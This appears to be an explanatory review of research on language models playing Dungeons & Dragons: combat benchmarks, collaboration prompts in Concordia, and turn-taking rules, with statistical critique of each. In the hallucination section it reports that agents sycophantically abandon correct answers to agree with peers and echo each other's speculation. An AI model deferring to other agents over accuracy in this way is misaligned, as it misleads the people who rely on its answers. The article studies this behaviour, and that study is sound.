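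These numbers are made up, but one model in the study was well behind the other two, which is the situation where this can happen. Research on cooperation also depends on a comparison that such a judge can't make, between games played by the same model under different conditions. Researchers need that comparison to learn whether messages help, or whether a party does better when its members can't see the whole map. A correlation calculated separately within each model's games would be evidence that a judge can make it.

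Software can check the engine's log, without a judge, to see whether a target was dead or a spell slot was empty. It can't so easily determine whether a line sounds like a druid or whether a retreat was wise, so the judges' agreement with people matters most for Acting Quality and the harder judgements in Tactical Optimality.

### The 2,000 human players

UC San Diego's announcement, which Wargamer dates to January 20, 2026, makes the surprising claim that the models played against "over 2,000 experienced D&D players" whom the researchers had recruited. Semafor and Felton repeated the number within two days.

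The abstract of *Setting the DC* describes a simulator that runs combat automatically, with language models as the game master, the players and the monsters. It doesn't mention human opponents. ScienceBlog and Petrova, who describe the experiment in the most detail, don't report any either. They mention people as raters who checked the judges, and as players who could join a future game.

The number is also hard to reconcile with the experiment's design. Two thousand people across 27 scenarios would be about 74 per scenario. That would be a very large study for this field, and their results against the models would have been its most interesting finding. UC San Diego gives no win rate or score for them. Perhaps the figure counts people who contributed to the project in some other way, but that is a guess. Without human results, the experiment is evidence only about how models play with each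 other.

Even if a contest were confirmed, it would provide little evidence about whether people and models cooperate well. Testing that would require putting them in the same party and comparing mixed parties with all-human and all-model ones.

### Fights the models may have read about

The three fights come from *Lost Mine of Phandelver*, which Wizards of the Coast published in 2014 in a starter set for beginners. Many groups have played it, and players have written widely online about its opening fight, the goblin ambush. All three models very likely saw something about it in training.

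The researchers generated the maps by program, so the agents could not have learned from a walkthrough where to take cover. But an agent might still have learned how many hit points a goblin usually has, that Klarg is the main threat, and what other groups tried. This could help with tactics. It could also make a party look better coordinated than it is, because four agents trained on the same advice can attack the same monster without communicating.

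Remembering the published adventure would help much less with the tool scores, because no write-up of it explains which function in D&D Agents checks line of sight or what details the call needs. The models may have had similar exposure to the adventure, so comparing them with each other is safer than judging their tactics in absolute terms. Memory can also hurt when a scenario's numbers differ from the published ones, since an agent that trusts its memory over the engine's reports will make the kind of state error the study was counting.

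To measure the effect, researchers could disguise the fights by renaming the goblins, changing their hit points and weapons, and giving Klarg's abilities to a creature nobody has written about, then see how far the tactical scores fall. Or they could write new fights from the public rules, as Ismayilov and colleagues did for *DungeonBench*.

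## Combat benchmarks in which one model plays the whole party

Ismayilov and colleagues published DungeonBench in July 2026. It has 20 single fights and five longer scenarios, called days, of three to five consecutive fights each. One model makes every decision for the party, and a program with fixed rules of thumb controls the monsters, so every model faces the same opponent. The tested models date from the first half of 2026 or slightly earlier. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April and followed it with Claude Fable 5 in June.

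### Choosing from a list

Whenever a character in DungeonBench must make a decision, the engine sends the model a list of every legal action, each with an identifier. The model replies with one identifier, and the engine carries out that action. If the reply isn't on the list, the engine prompts the model again. The model can therefore choose a poor action, but it can't attempt an impossible attack, as an agent in *Setting the DC* could.

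One such list comes from a fight against an androsphinx. The character can cast Sacred Flame at it, cast the protective spell Sanctuary, run towards it, use the object that the objective depends on, skip the action or end the turn. The full lists are much longer, averaging between 47 and 68 options depending on the type of fight, and the longest has 1,159. Even a fighter in a duel with one goblin can move to 168 places. Some of these can be reached by two routes of equal length, one of which passes the goblin and gives it a free attack. The list doesn't show the difference, so a careful model looks up the routes before it moves.

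Area spells would make the lists longer still, because a wizard can aim a Fireball at any point, including in mid-air. On a hypothetical map 20 squares wide, 20 deep and 5 high, that is 2,000 points. The engine instead takes one coordinate at a time. The model picks a value for x, then a value for y from those that are legal with that x, then a height, so it chooses from three lists with at most 45 entries in total. The drawback is that the model needs to work out the whole target point before it gives the first coordinate, because that choice limits the other two.

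A spell can be legal under the rules and still achieve nothing. In one run of Moonhook Eyrie, a fight set among broken platforms, the wizard Vael casts Fireball, but something blocks it and it explodes in the wrong place, hitting nobody.

Along with the list, the model gets a summary of the battle. It covers the positions, hit points, conditions and spell slots of the visible combatants, the terrain, the spells still in effect, progress towards the objective and a history of events. Spells and monster abilities appear by name only, but the model can look up their rules. The summary shows what the party as a whole can see, so it leaves out invisible monsters. In runs that cover a day of several fights, the model is also told which fights are coming.

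### The single fights

Each model played the 20 single fights three times, with different random seeds, for a total of 60.

| Model | Fights won | Party hit points left | Members alive at the end | Rule look-ups per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 80% | 93% | 1.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 79% | 93% | 1.38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 72% | 59% | 78% | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 68% | 67% | 82% | 3.27 |
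| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 65% | 82% | 0.52 |

Models that looked up more rules did not win more often. DeepSeek V4 made six times as many look-ups as Claude Opus 4.7 but won equally often.

Together, the models lost 76 of the 300 fights. In 38, the monsters defeated the whole party. In another 25, the party was essentially intact but failed its objective or lost a race to reach one. In the other 13, the party was worn down but not wiped out.

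The parties lost these scenarios in different ways. In one, an invisible monster wiped out parties that kept attacking it at a disadvantage. In West Tower, the opponents often secured the objective before doing the party much harm. On Stonecut Bridge, where a thief carries off a talisman, the party often survived but spent too many turns on moves and attacks of little value.

A third of the defeats therefore happened to a healthy party that was doing the wrong thing. Human players would recognise the mistake, in which everyone fights the nearest monster and nobody goes after the thief. They might make it because each player assumes somebody else will go, but here the same model decided for everyone, so the cause must be in its planning.

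### Days with shared resources

Within a day, hit points, spell slots and potions carry over from one fight to the next, and the party can take only one or two short rests. The party must win every fight to clear the day. Each model played each of the five days once. Ismayilov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Claude Opus 4.7 for these runs because a day takes hundreds of decisions and is expensive to run.

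| Model | Days cleared | Party hit points left | Members alive at the end | Decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | 58% | 80% | 328 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 38% | 55% | 391 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1 of 5 | 50% | 65% | 354 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 5 | 50% | 60% | 354 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 5 | 20% | 20% | 361 |

Grok 4.3 won slightly more single fights than DeepSeek V4, but its party finished them in worse health. That doesn't matter when no other fight follows, but Grok 4.3 completed none of the adventuring days, which consist of several fights.

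Using a spell slot early can cause a defeat later. In the Moonhook Eyrie run, Aurel, an 11th-level cleric, casts a healing spell with the character's only 6th-level slot, which a short rest doesn't restore. There is no reason to save the slot in a single fight, but Moonhook Eyrie is also the first of four fights in a day called Starfall Observatory, which ends against a mummy lord. The designers intended the party's remaining high-level slots to decide that last fight. A model that plays the first fight as if it were the only one will reach the last without its best healing spell, and its defeat will be recorded as a loss to the mummy lord.

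Rests are harder to judge. In Graywatch March, Cassian and Nix rest after the first of the day's three fights. Cassian leaves the second fight with 8 of 33 hit points, and the party has no rest left. Under the rules in 5thSRD's *Resting*, a character heals during a short rest by spending hit dice, and a 5th-level character has five of them. Cassian needed 14 hit points at the first rest, which probably took two or three dice, and the others went unused.

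Taking the rest later would have put those dice to use. But Cassian would then have started the second fight with 19 hit points, and the blows Cassian took in that fight did 25 damage, enough to knock Cassian out. To delay the rest, the party would have had to keep Cassian out of reach or find other healing. As it was, the party won with Caldrin on 17 of 44 hit points and the other three on 0, so one or two more hits on Caldrin would have meant defeat.

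Some days failed for reasons other than rationing. No model cleared Kestrel Approach, which accounts for five of the 19 failed days, even though every model kept its party alive there. Ismayilov and colleagues conclude that the models didn't recognise what the objective required. Kestrel Approach opens with West Tower, where parties also failed in good health when they played it as a single fight.

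The adventuring days in DungeonBench are also shorter than the game's designers had in mind. D&D Beyond's *Building Combat Encounters* puts a typical party's limit at about six to eight medium or hard fights a day. A DungeonBench day has at most five, although some are against opponents as dangerous as an ancient dragon.

### What 60 fights and five days can show

The standard error of a win rate, the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of fights. For Gemini 3.1 Pro this is √(0.83 × 0.17/60), or about 5 percentage points, which matches the figure Ismayilov and colleagues report. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5 is a single fight, which is too small to show that it is the better player.

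The formula assumes that the 60 fights are independent, but they are 20 fights played three times each. A party that can't find the invisible monster with one set of dice rolls will probably struggle with a different set too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that repeated answers to the same question violate this assumption, so the standard error has to account for the grouping. On one reading test, this correction tripled the standard error.

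How much it matters here depends on the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines as the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. With three runs per fight, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is that share. If ρ is 0.5, Gemini's standard error rises from 4.8 points to 6.9. If the dice never change the result, ρ is 1 and the standard error is 8.4, the same as for 20 fights. More seeds can't bring it below that level, but more scenarios can. (The correction is for claims about fights in general. Someone interested only in these 20 doesn't need it.)

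Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all of them played the same fights. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each question, which cancels out the difficulty of the question. Gemini's 15-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 has a standard error of 7.7 points if the two sets of results are unrelated, and 5.5 points if their correlation is 0.5. Allowing for the repeated seeds would probably raise both standard errors. The lead is likely but not certain to be real.

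In an earlier experiment, a model's success in one kind of fight did not carry over to another. *Reinforcement Learning Environment with LLM-Controlled Adversary in D&D 5th Edition Combat* reports two tournaments of one-on-one duels between 2nd-level characters, with 30 duels for each pairing. When every character was a fighter, a small language model, Mistral 7B, won 174 of its 240 duels and came first of nine. When the characters could also be clerics, rogues or wizards, it won 107 and came seventh, and small networks trained by reinforcement learning took the top four places. Running more fighter-only duels would not have revealed this drop. Mistral's unusable replies were replaced with random moves, so its scores partly measure whether it could follow the answer format. None of these duels involved a party, and the researchers leave cooperation among party members to future work.

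The usual formula for a 95% interval is unreliable with only five days. For two days out of five it gives −3% to 83%, although a clear rate can't be negative, and for Grok 4.3's zero out of five it gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that such intervals miss the true value far too often. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 5% to 85% for two out of five, and from 0% to 52% for Grok's zero out of five. Bowyer and colleagues consider that method too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, which gives 12% to 77% for two out of five. These results therefore don't establish a ranking of the models.

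These results also don't establish that the models ration their resources badly. Ismayilov and colleagues take Gemini's drop from 83% of fights won to 40% of days cleared as a sign of poor budgeting, badly timed rests and a lack of tactical discipline. But even a party that started every fight fully healed, with an 83% chance of winning it, would clear a three-fight day only 57% of the time (0.83³), a four-fight day 47% of the time and a five-fight day 39% of the time. Three of the days have three fights, one has four and one has five, so this party would clear 2.6 of the five days on average, compared with Gemini's two.

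For the four models that played both kinds of scenario, the same calculation predicts about eight cleared days out of 20, but they cleared five. Worn-down parties losing more often could explain the shortfall, though chance alone would produce one at least as large roughly one time in eight. The prediction also assumes that the linked fights are as hard as the single ones. Three of the single fights, including the one in the mummy lord's chapel, also appear late in Starfall Observatory, so researchers could test the effect of wear more directly by running each of them many times with a fresh party and with the party that the earlier fights left behind.

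### What central control leaves out

All party members in DungeonBench share the same information. When the model moves the ranger, it can also see how many spell slots the cleric has left. In the card game Hanabi, by contrast, players can't see their own hands. The party members in DungeonBench also have nobody to talk to, and the model replies with only an identifier, plus a few details for some decisions.

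The characters can't disagree, either. Between fights, the engine prompts for a single yes-or-no decision on whether the whole party rests. At a table, Cassian's player would want to stop, Nix's might want to press on, and they would have to settle it.

The engine also detects opportunities to help. When Aurel falls, it pauses the game outside Vael's turn to offer Vael the Feather Fall spell, which slows the fall. A human player would have to pay attention during someone else's turn and remember having the spell.

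At each decision, the prompt gives the model the current state and a history of public events, but not its plans or reasoning from earlier turns, which complicates the idea of a single mind directing the party. If the model planned to save Vael's reaction for Aurel's next fall, it has to work that out again. The party's moves fit together because the same model works from the same facts each time. Giving each character its own copy of the model would therefore change almost nothing unless each copy also had its own memory.

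### Running the same fights both ways

Ismayilov and colleagues list separate controllers for party members as a possible extension, along with versions that hide enemy traits and future rooms. The most useful experiment would keep the fights, dice, monsters and model the same and change only who controls each party member and what each controller knows. The results in this table are invented to show how to read it.

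| Version | What each agent sees | Wins out of 60 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| One controller with notes | Everything the party can see | 50 |
| Four agents with private notes and messages | Everything the party can see | 46 |
| Four agents with private notes and messages | Its own character sheet and surroundings | 37 |

The drop of four wins between the top two rows would come from the difficulty of coordinating separate decisions. The further drop of nine would come from dividing the information among the agents, including any failure to share it. The single controller also gets notes, because otherwise the comparison would measure the effect of memory too.

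*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) shows how to divide the information fairly. Two agents have to get through a maze, and each has a map with half the cells hidden. Together the maps show the whole maze, so the pair has the same information as a single agent with the full map. The agents also have to agree on every move. In DungeonBench, the four partial views would likewise have to add up to the single controller's view.

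Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in programming. In *CooperBench*, they gave two features of a software project either to one agent or to two agents who could message each other. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, which Khatua and colleagues describe as around 50% lower than one agent doing both jobs. Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent them too late, left questions unanswered and broke promises. A Dungeons & Dragons party might do better, since each member sees the result of the others' turns before acting, whereas the programming agents worked at the same time in separate copies of the project.

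Some of the loss may come from deciding who does what. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams of coding agents with tasks assigned in advance had a median speed-up of 1.36 times. For teams that divided the work themselves, the median was 0.88, which is slower than a single agent. This suggests a fourth version of the experiment, in which one party member names the targets and the others choose how to attack them.

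Separate control could also be better. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a system for robot teams in which each robot's own language model takes part in the planning, and which did better overall than a system with a central planner. In one failure, the central planner misjudged the team's progress and left every robot idle. The comparison was between two whole systems, so other differences may explain part of the result. DungeonBench's engine gives the controller an accurate, up-to-date summary, which makes that particular mistake less likely. But the models there used 15,000 to 79,000 tokens (word pieces) per decision in the single fights and 70,000 to 163,000 on the days, and an agent with only one character to think about might overlook less.

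Sixty fights would be too few to detect a drop from 83% to 73%. That would take about 265 fights per version (at a 5% significance level and 80% power), even if every fight were independent. Comparing individual choices would take less computation. Researchers could save the game at the moment Aurel starts to fall, then ask the single controller and Vael's separate agent, many times each, whether to cast Feather Fall. They could do this both with and without a message from Aurel asking for help.

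## Prompting experiments on collaboration outside combat

Joshi and colleagues, at the University of Bristol, stopped their games before any fighting began. Three agents, each with its own character sheet and memory, played the opening of an adventure, and a fourth acted as game master. The players had to question whoever needed their help, make a plan and start investigating. The researchers changed the prompts along the way to see whether the agents would work together more. Their workshop paper, published in November 2025, reports about ten runs per experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

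### How Concordia runs a game

The agents ran in Concordia, a Google software library for simulating groups of people. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) describe the library in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. It has a game master, a role borrowed from tabletop games, and agents state their actions in plain English.

Each agent has a long-term memory and a working memory. The long-term memory is a growing list of sentences that records everything the agent has observed. It soon becomes too long to put in a prompt, so a set of components searches it. Each component updates a short statement about one subject, such as the agent's plan or location. These statements make up the working memory. The model chooses an action from them alone, by sampling from p(· | f(z)), where z is the set of statements, f arranges them into a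 prompt and p is the language model. An agent can therefore act as if it hadn't witnessed an event because no component retrieved it.

Three of the components in the Bristol agents answer questions that Concordia borrows from the political scientists March and Olsen: what kind of situation the agent is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person would do in such a situation. The agent doesn't compare the likely results of several options and pick the best. It helps its companions if that seems to be what its character would do in the situation it believes it is in.

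A turn works like this (the example is invented):

1. The game master tells a player's agent what its character can observe, such as scratching noises under the floor.
2. The agent states what its character attempts. She goes down to the cellar to look for a hole.
3. The game master decides whether this is possible and writes an event statement, for instance that she finds a gap behind the barrels.
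4. The game master stores the event in its own memory, updates anything it is tracking, such as money, and sends an observation to each player whose character would notice.

Concordia can also compute some of these results with ordinary code. The Bristol game master was a language model that itself judged whether an action was valid, and the researchers left out the structured parts of the game, such as combat. The results therefore depend partly on the game master's judgments.

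### The rats in the brewery

In the main adventure, a brewery owner hires three strangers to get rid of large black rats that came out of a cellar wall. In the other, a magical walrus asks them to find its missing child, an otter that was spying on a city. The researchers limited every run to 30 minutes of computing.

| Experiment | Runs | Adventure | Players' goals | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
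| 1, first half | 5 | Rats | Individual | One short prompt |
| 1, second half | 5 | Rats | Common | One prompt, revised between runs |
| 2 | 10 | Rats | Common | Split between players and game master, revised between runs |
| 3 | 10 | Rats | Common | Final version from experiment 2 |
| 4 | 10 | Otter | Common | Same structure, new content |

When the players had individual goals, the party split up immediately. Player One crept down the cellar stairs, while Player Two sat at a food cart in a plaza in another city and Player Three was at a stall nearby. Joshi and colleagues then gave all three the same goal, which was to collaborate, listen to the game master and complete the owner's task. According to their appendix, this change alone did not make the agents more collaborative, because they were still in different places.

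The researchers removed the name of the city because it seemed to be encouraging the agents to invent locations. After that, one agent was in a café, another was on a boat near a lighthouse, a third had been on a beach holiday, and someone took out a laptop. The researchers then used a longer prompt with the owner's full briefing, and one agent's ship sailed away from Somalia.

A common goal does little to help agents collaborate if they don't share an understanding of their situation. Human players all hear the game master describe the same room, but each of these agents inferred its situation separately. An agent that has inferred it is at the seaside can try to collaborate and still never go near the rats.

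In experiment 2, the researchers divided the long prompt into parts. All the agents received a short background, which stated that only the three players and the owner were in the brewery. A separate premise set the opening scene. The game master also received a list of facts, including that the players get to know each other before investigating the basement. After this fact was added, the agents talked about their pasts and agreed on a strategy before going down. The statement about who was present helped with the problem of invented characters. In one run, a brewmaster and an innkeeper who were not part of the written adventure had a repetitive argument about the rats.

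### Counting collaborative actions

The researchers read the transcripts and labelled the players' actions by hand in three ways. They marked an action as collaborative if several characters were working together, and as independent if the characters were pursuing different subtasks. They also recorded whether the action moved the party towards its goal and whether it fitted the story or disrupted it.

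They summarised each set of runs with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. If ten runs contain 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 20 collaborative actions, the ordinary mean is 4.5, mostly because of the 20. The interquartile mean is 3, because it leaves out two and a half runs at each end (the third and eighth values count half).

| Collaborative actions per run | Player One | Player Two | Player Three |
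|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt (experiment 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| After restructuring (experiment 2) | 4.375 | 2.5 | 5.125 |
| Repeats (experiment 3) | 6.75 | 4.625 | 5.5 |

These figures don't quite fit the definition of an interquartile mean, which for ten whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.1. Every figure in the paper is a multiple of 0.125. Dropping only the highest and lowest of ten runs would produce such figures, as would taking the midpoint between the two quartiles. Both explanations require ten runs per row, in which case the first row mixes five runs with individual goals and five with a common goal, so it isn't a clean baseline for either.

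The agents also took more actions overall. Player Three went from about three labelled actions per run to about seven after the restructuring, so some of the extra collaboration comes from increased activity. Increased activity doesn't explain all of it, though, because Player Two's independent actions stayed near 2 throughout (2, 2.375 and 1.875) while collaborative actions rose from roughly 43% of the total to 51% and then 71%.

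Joshi and colleagues write that the increases are statistically significant, but their appendix supports this for only some of the players. With ten runs on each side of the comparison and the extremes trimmed, a t-statistic (the size of a difference relative to its chance variation) must exceed about 2.2 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Size of t-statistic for collaborative actions | Player One | Player Two | Player Three |
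|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 against 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 2.98 |
| Experiment 1 against 3 | 1.05 | 2.24 | 19.05 |

The increase is clear for Player Three, who began with almost no collaborative actions, and borderline for Player Two. For Player One it could easily be chance. The researchers also ran 54 such tests (three players, six labels and three comparisons), so two or three would probably be significant even if the prompts had no effect.

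They found no significant change in independent actions when they compared the first prompt with the later ones. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because ten runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The numbers for independent actions are also hard to reconcile. For Player One, the appendix lists an effect of 1.33 standard deviations between experiments 1 and 2, which would normally go with a t-statistic of about 3, but it lists a t-statistic of 0.

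### What could have caused the increase

Between the first prompt and the last, the researchers changed the goals, gave the game master a list of facts, split up the prompt, and made the scene description much longer. Any of these changes could have produced the increase. The common goal alone probably wasn't enough, since it failed when they tried it, but they tested that exact version only briefly before changing the prompt again.

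The player instructions also say it is important to "collaborate with the other players on the task at hand", and the common goal repeats this. The game master's facts even state that the players get to know each other, spend a short time planning and head into the basement. Planning and investigating are two of the three subtasks that the researchers counted as progress, so an agent could score well by going along with a game master who already knew what the party was going to do.

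Prompts in simulations of groups often push agents toward the behaviour being studied. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 such studies. Among those on collaboration and division of labour that gave enough information to judge, only 27.8% used prompts that left agents free to behave otherwise. The audit makes an exception for projects that set out to engineer a behaviour, where it doesn't matter whether the behaviour arises unprompted. The Bristol project is mostly of this kind, since a stand-in for an absent player can be told to cooperate. Its experiments provide evidence about whether a small model can follow that instruction, but very little about whether it would cooperate without it.

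Another difficulty is that the researchers revised the prompts to fix failures they saw in the brewery transcripts, then measured the agents in the same brewery. The otter adventure is a better test because its story was new. Player One's collaborative actions rose again there, while the other two players' stayed about level. But nobody ran the otter adventure with a short prompt, so we can't tell how much the restructured prompt contributed. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that had separate phases for developing and evaluating agents, and tested them in unfamiliar social situations.

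The people who wrote the prompts seem to have also labelled the transcripts, and they report no check of whether a second reader would agree with the labels. They suggest that experienced players could settle on better labels. It would also help if the readers didn't know which prompt had produced each transcript.

Eight versions of the brewery prompt could separate the causes, covering every combination of individual or common goals, with or without the game master's facts, and in one piece or split up. The background information would have to be the same in all eight. Ten runs of each would take 40 hours at the current limit. Each comparison would then have 40 runs on either side, enough to detect a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations. A single sentence made a difference in the FIREBALL tests, and Vezhnevets and colleagues also recommend varying details of the wording that shouldn't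 matter, to check that they don't.

Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, distinguish between users who want to compare AI systems, users who want a good story and users who want a realistic model of society, and argue that no single scenario can serve all three equally well. The Bristol game master was told to make the game fun and steer straying players back to the story. Those instructions are good for running a game, but they hide some of the failures that an experimenter would want to count.

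### How a guess becomes a fact

In one of the brewery runs, Player Three suggests that the rats might be "some kind of darkspawn or corrupted creatures". The owner had said only that they were large and black and might be connected to the site's history. Player One replies that the darkspawn theory "isn't entirely out of the question".

This speculation is harmless so far, and human players do the same. But in Concordia, the guess can come to be treated as fact. Player Three's remark enters Player One's long-term memory as an observation. The next time Player One assesses the situation, a component may retrieve the remark and summarise it without the "might". Player One then mentions darkspawn as if they were known to be there, which sounds to Player Three like confirmation from a second source. If the game master includes the exchange in an event statement, all three players may receive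 it back with the game master's authority, even though none of them has looked at a rat.

Language models tend to agree too readily. Joshi and colleagues attribute this tendency, called sycophancy, to training that rewards models for pleasing people. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a study of models debating questions with known answers, agents switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' reasoning. Prompting them to value correctness over agreement didn't reduce these switches.

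*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) measured the spread of unsupported claims more directly. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading each other's answers between rounds. Without safeguards, the amplification factor was 1.34, where a value above 1 means false claims grew as the agents talked. Checking claims against outside sources, trusting unreliable agents less and sometimes isolating them reduced the factor to 1.08.

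*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite. In this study, models in a chain took turns revising an answer. In chains of three, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, though factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%. One difference is that revising an answer involves looking for mistakes, which a player trying to keep a conversation going has less reason to do.

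The order of the models could also explain the improvement. Llama 3 70B's average score in the study matches the score of the last agent in the three-model chains to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average matches that of the first agents. Apparently GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer and Llama always wrote the third. The improvement may therefore have come from ending with a model that scores better on this measure rather than from revision.

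Both studies used questions with correct answers, so neither settles what would happen in the brewery. A game master can decide mid-session that the rats really are darkspawn, and many human game masters would if the players' theory was better than the book's. An invented fact harms the game when it contradicts something the game master is committed to, or when the players each invent a different one. The laptop and the trip to Somalia clearly harmed the game, but the darkspawn might have improved the adventure.

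### Why some independence may help

Joshi and colleagues suggest that a moderate number of independent actions helps a party by breaking up loops in which agents keep repeating and endorsing each other's inventions. Similar loops occur in other conversations between models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) includes a discussion of school uniforms that ends with Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini complimenting each other on their thoughtfulness in nearly the same words. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept producing similar text. Two players who kept praising their shared plan in this way would probably be labelled collaborative every time they spoke.

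A character who leaves the conversation to go down to the cellar brings back information from the game master, not from another player. If the game master describes an ordinary nest there, the party can drop the darkspawn theory.

It also helps for players to form an opinion before hearing everyone else's. Suppose three players each have a 70% chance of correctly guessing where the rats are coming from. The party is right 70% of the time if the other two agree with whoever speaks first, but 78% of the time if all three decide separately and then take a majority vote (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The gain is smaller when the players tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when all three run on Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when each corrected its own answer in isolation than when they debated without guidance.

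Coordination sometimes requires agents to act differently from one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses a game in which a group's guesses must add up to a hidden number, and the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 15 short and three agents each add 15, they overshoot by 30. One version of the prompt includes an instruction to consider what roles the other agents may be playing and to complement them. In the brewery, one player might question the owner while another searches the cellar. This divides the work sensibly, but under the Bristol labels it could count as independent action because the two players are on different subtasks.

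The experiments don't support the suggestion that independent actions had a positive effect, though it is plausible. Joshi and colleagues infer this effect because collaboration rose and unproductive actions fell while independent actions stayed the same. But independent actions that stayed the same can't explain the changes in the other two. The fall in unproductive actions also didn't last. Player One's figure fell from 3 with the first prompt to 1.875 after the restructuring, then rose to 4.5 in the repeats. The other two players' figures returned almost to where they had started.

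The researchers could get a better answer from the existing transcripts, because they labelled actions for both collaboration and progress. They could count how often independent actions led to progress, and check whether progress was more likely after a player broke away from a conversation that had become repetitive. A new experiment could plant the darkspawn theory in one agent's memory, have the game master treat the rats as ordinary, and count the turns until the party abandons the theory. Running it with and without a player who is free to go and look would directly test the value of independence.

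## Experiments on turn-taking in group play

A player needs a turn to break off a conversation about darkspawn and go down to the cellar. In combat, characters act in initiative order. Outside combat, the game master can call on players, as recommended in D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, a chapter of official advice for new game masters. But for much of a session, players choose when to speak as they plan, argue and talk in character, and the game master only needs to join in if someone has a question.

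Some games let the players choose who acts next, even in a fight. The fantasy game Daggerheart has no initiative, according to the *Turn Order & Action Economy* section of its rules. The turn goes to whoever would naturally act next in the story, to someone who hasn't had one in a while, or to whoever a special rule names. Groups that want more structure can give each player three tokens to spend on turns. A player who has used all three waits until everyone else has too, according to DMDavid's *Making the Best of Roleplaying Games Like Draw Steel and Daggerheart*.

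An agent that chooses when to speak can interrupt, leave a question unanswered, or start speaking at the same time as another player. A fixed order prevents these mistakes because the software prompts one agent at a time, and that agent only has to produce an action. When a game master calls on players, the game master has to work out who should speak, for example by noticing that a rogue who has been quiet has seen something.

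### A murder mystery with rules for conversation

In 1974 the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described how people manage this without a referee. Their rules apply in order:

1. If the current speaker selects someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak next.
2. If the speaker selects nobody, anyone can select themselves by starting to talk.
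3. If nobody starts, the current speaker can continue.

In conversation analysis, a question and its answer form an adjacency pair, in which the first part obliges someone to supply the second. If Kozue asks Masato where he was last night and Yukiko starts talking about a ring, everyone notices that Masato hasn't answered.

Nonomura and Mori (2024), in *Who Speaks Next?*, built these rules into a system in which four agents play a murder mystery. Each agent has a character sheet with secrets and missions, and the agents try to work out which of them killed Erika. Before an open turn, every agent writes a private thought, chooses to speak or listen, and rates the importance of its contribution from 0 to 9. The agent with the highest rating gets the turn. After each remark, the system uses a separate prompt to check whether the speaker has addressed someone. If so, that agent speaks next, and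 its prompt includes a note that a response is due.

The researchers generated 50 conversations of ten turns under each of three conditions. GPT-4o wrote the dialogue and detected who had been addressed, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the thoughts and ratings. For the journal version of *Who speaks next?*, three outside raters with years of experience in such games scored the transcripts. They gave one point for an ordinary clue a character shared, three for a sensitive or central clue, and ten for identifying a killer.

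| Condition | Who speaks next | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | Everyone once per round, in random order | 5.89 | 3.07 |
| Self-selection only | The agent with the highest importance rating | 4.61 | 2.08 |
| Both rules | The agent just addressed, otherwise the highest rating | 7.45 | 4.13 |

Only the difference between the full system, which has both rules, and self-selection is statistically significant. The full system's lead over equal turns is 1.56 points, with a standard error of about 0.73, which falls just short of significance after correcting for three comparisons. In the preprint, Nonomura and Mori scored the conversations themselves and also found a significant lead over equal turns. The outside raters' scores are more trustworthy than those earlier ones.

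GPT-4 also counted remarks that made the conversation break down. The full system usually had about one such remark in ten turns, while the other two conditions had between one and eight. An ignored question counts as a breakdown, so this measure favours the full system, which gives the next turn to the agent who should answer. The system also tells that agent to respond, so some of the improvement may come from the instruction rather than the order of turns. Adding the instruction to the equal-turns condition could separate the two effects.

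One transcript shows how self-selection fails. Kozue takes seven of the ten turns and ends by asking Takeshi the same question twice in a row, since he never gets a turn to answer. The agents' importance ratings were nearly useless for sharing out turns because they were all 7, 8 or 9. Kozue's agent chose 9 half the time, and Masato's only 12% of the time. Nonomura and Mori attribute this difference to the characters' secrets, and Kozue is the murderer. But if every agent asked to speak on every turn and the ratings were independent, Kozue would get only about 39% of the turns. Kozue's seven turns out of ten suggest that the game was unusual or that high ratings came in runs.

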